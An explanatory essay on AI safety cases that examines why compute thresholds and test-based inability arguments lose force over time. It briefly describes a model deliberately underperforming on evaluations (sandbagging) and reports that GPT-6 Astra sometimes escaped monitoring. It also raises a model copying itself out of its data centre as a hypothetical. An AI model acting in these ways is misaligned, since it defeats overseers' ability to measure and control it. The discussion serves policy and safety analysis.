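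The statistical methods also have problems. Whitfill objected that one of Ho's papers assumes every company has equally good training methods at any given time, and that progress could be up to nine times slower without that assumption. Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI review, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks the evidence supports a severalfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

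Researchers also dispute where the gains come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of them to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more in larger training runs. The paper estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times for large runs, whereas Ho's 2024 paper implied 22,000 times over a decade. For tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could be only 20 times. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for large runs is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

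If that account is right, some of the measured progress came from using more compute, and the compute requirement may fall more slowly for a developer under a fixed compute limit. Epoch AI thinks better data probably explains much of the rest. A developer can improve her data without more compute, so a compute limit does little to slow that progress.

### A fixed threshold over three years

Suppose a regulator finds in December 2026 that the best known method needs 10²⁶ FLOP to produce some dangerous ability, and she limits training to 10²⁵. The margin is ten. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, which is at the low end of the estimates, the margin shrinks as follows:

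| Date | Compute needed | Margin over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 10²⁶ | 10 |
| December 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 |
| December 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 |
| December 2029 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.37 |

After three years, a developer could produce the ability with little more than a third of the permitted compute. To keep a margin of ten, the regulator would have had to lower the limit to 3.7 × 10²³. In general, if the margin is M and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the margin lasts

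log M ÷ log r years

A tenfold margin in training compute lasts a little over two years if progress is threefold a year, and one year if it is tenfold, which is Epoch AI's guess. At the top of Epoch AI's range, the margin lasts seven months.

European governments have been asking for a higher threshold instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years, so more and more models cross any fixed threshold. Raising the threshold keeps it focused on the most advanced models, in line with the AI Act's requirement that thresholds "reflect the state of the art". A threshold that rises with the largest models is reasonable for allocating regulatory work, but it cannot also mark the least compute that a dangerous model needs, because that amount is falling.

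### What the training count leaves out

A count of training operations excludes the computation a model uses after training, yet developers now get much of their improvement by letting models work longer on each question. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on some mathematics and science tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also lists a finding that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

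The extra compute a model uses when answering is tiny compared with the training thresholds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, costing about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model takes roughly two operations per weight to process a token. If it uses 100 billion weights for each token, an attempt that uses all 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one part in 500,000 of the EU threshold. Thousands of attempts would add less than 1 per cent to the compute that went into the model.

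Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. In an early example, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the compute used to train the student and leave out the teacher's. Copying a teacher does not by itself make the student more capable than the teacher, so a compute threshold might still catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss models distilled from it.

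An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from larger ones, according to the National Law Review. Legislators then adopted California's definition of a covered model, which has no clause on distillation.

### Whether a capable model could run elsewhere

A developer may also argue for containment by claiming that her model needs specialised hardware to run, so it could not operate elsewhere if someone stole it or it copied itself out of the data centre.

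Running a model mainly requires enough memory to hold its weights, which is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used for each. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, so holding them would take 44 cards. However, cloud companies rent out servers with eight of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte data-centre chips, which together have 2.3 terabytes. Someone with less memory can also load the weights from disk a piece at a time, but the model then runs much more slowly. Memory limits therefore prevent people from running the model at a useful speed on a gaming computer, but not from running it on a rented server.

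Nor does it keep the model's abilities from reaching smaller machines. Epoch AI and AISI have both measured how long it takes for freely downloadable models to match the best closed ones:

| What matched the earlier frontier | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models that run on one gaming card (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
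| Open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates may understate the lag. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. However, AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

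None of these measured lags is longer than a year, and open models already have serious capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Browser makers had relied on attackers needing more time than that. A developer can still use the size of her model's weights to argue that those particular weights are hard to run, but she needs a forecast about other developers' models to argue that the capability will stay in data centres.

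### Inability cases built on tests

Tests of what a model can do are better evidence than a count of its training operations. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could use such tests to argue that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The developer first chooses the easiest ways the model might do harm, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In the paper's example, a person with some technical background but no security training uses the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The model reaches the harm threshold if it raises this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

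The developer then picks proxy tasks, such as exercises that involve finding a hidden string on a deliberately vulnerable computer. She measures how real novices and apprentices do on them to learn what score would matter. She then tests the model, sometimes alone and sometimes with people using it. If it stays below the apprentices' score in every setting, she concludes that it cannot provide the extra help.

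Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. A developer who wants to release the model has an incentive to choose tasks it does badly on. Her testers may not try hard enough, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. To guard against weak testing, they recommend that she give the model tools, fine-tune it on good examples and keep improving the prompts until further work brings little gain. But a hostile state might have better training examples than she does. They therefore propose a conservative threshold, well below the score at which harm would begin, so that a moderate improvement by someone else does not make the model dangerous.

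In 2024, the models of the time were judged very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Extending that judgement to 2026 models requires new evidence, because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes escaped monitoring when testers instructed it to.

Such a safety case can stop being valid even if nobody changes the model. Epoch AI cites a 2023 study by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which found that individual improvements made after training, such as better tools and prompts, usually raise performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A user who applies newer techniques to the same model may therefore raise its capability well above the tested level. New types of attack can also make the chosen tasks irrelevant. Goemans and colleagues set no expiry date, but they require the developer to watch for new attacks after release, revise the case when conditions change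 and have a procedure for taking the model offline quickly. They concede that harm may occur before monitoring detects the problem, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its model.

### FrontierMath and Claude Opus 4

Test scores can rise fast. In July 2025 the best score on the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. An inability case that relied on models failing such problems would have seemed comfortable at first and been worthless 14 months later. Epoch AI also saw scores on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly rise from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months.

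Developers can tune a model to do well on a benchmark, so a high score may overstate what it can do in practice, but this does little to support an argument that relies on a low score. Developers also can't tell from a gap in scores, even one of 95 percentage points, how long the gap will last, because a score does not measure a resource that the model must accumulate at a known rate.

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards once a model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, did not need them. In May 2025, it lacked enough evidence of inability to reach the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4. It had "not yet determined" whether the new model needed the stronger safeguards, but introduced them anyway, including classifiers that block weapons-related answers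 and tighter security for the model's weights.

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far from dangerous. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 without having found that it was dangerous, and kept the option of removing them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. When the evidence about what the model could do became uncertain, Anthropic based its argument on what the safeguards would stop. The company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so outsiders still had to trust its judgement about what margin was sufficient.

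### A claim with an expiry date

A developer can use contingent estimates to support a safety case if it claims only what they show. The developer can state that on a given date, after serious attempts to elicit the capability, the model fell short of a harmful level by a stated amount. For example, it might report that a model with fine-tuning, current tools and 100 million tokens per attempt solved at most half as many tasks as a cybersecurity apprentice, and set the claim to expire after six months.

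She should also specify what would end it sooner, such as a new technique that raises the score by more than an agreed amount, or a large fall in the price of running the model, because attackers could then afford many more attempts. The fixed date is still useful because it applies even if nobody notices the new technique. If the margin is in training compute, the formula above gives a date, and a cautious developer would use the top of the range for progress rather than the middle. If the margin is a gap in test scores, no comparable formula exists, so she has to test more often.

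Goemans and colleagues treat the claims in their template as either true or false, but suggest attaching probabilities to them. That would let a reviewer see how much the conclusion depends on the claim that testers elicited the model's full capabilities, which is the hardest to support.

When the claim lapses, the developer needs a default response that does not require proof of danger. She can repeat the tests, add safeguards as Anthropic did, or take the model offline. A developer who publishes the weights cannot do any of this for copies that other people have downloaded, so her safety case would have to cover every future improvement in technique for as long as anyone keeps a copy.
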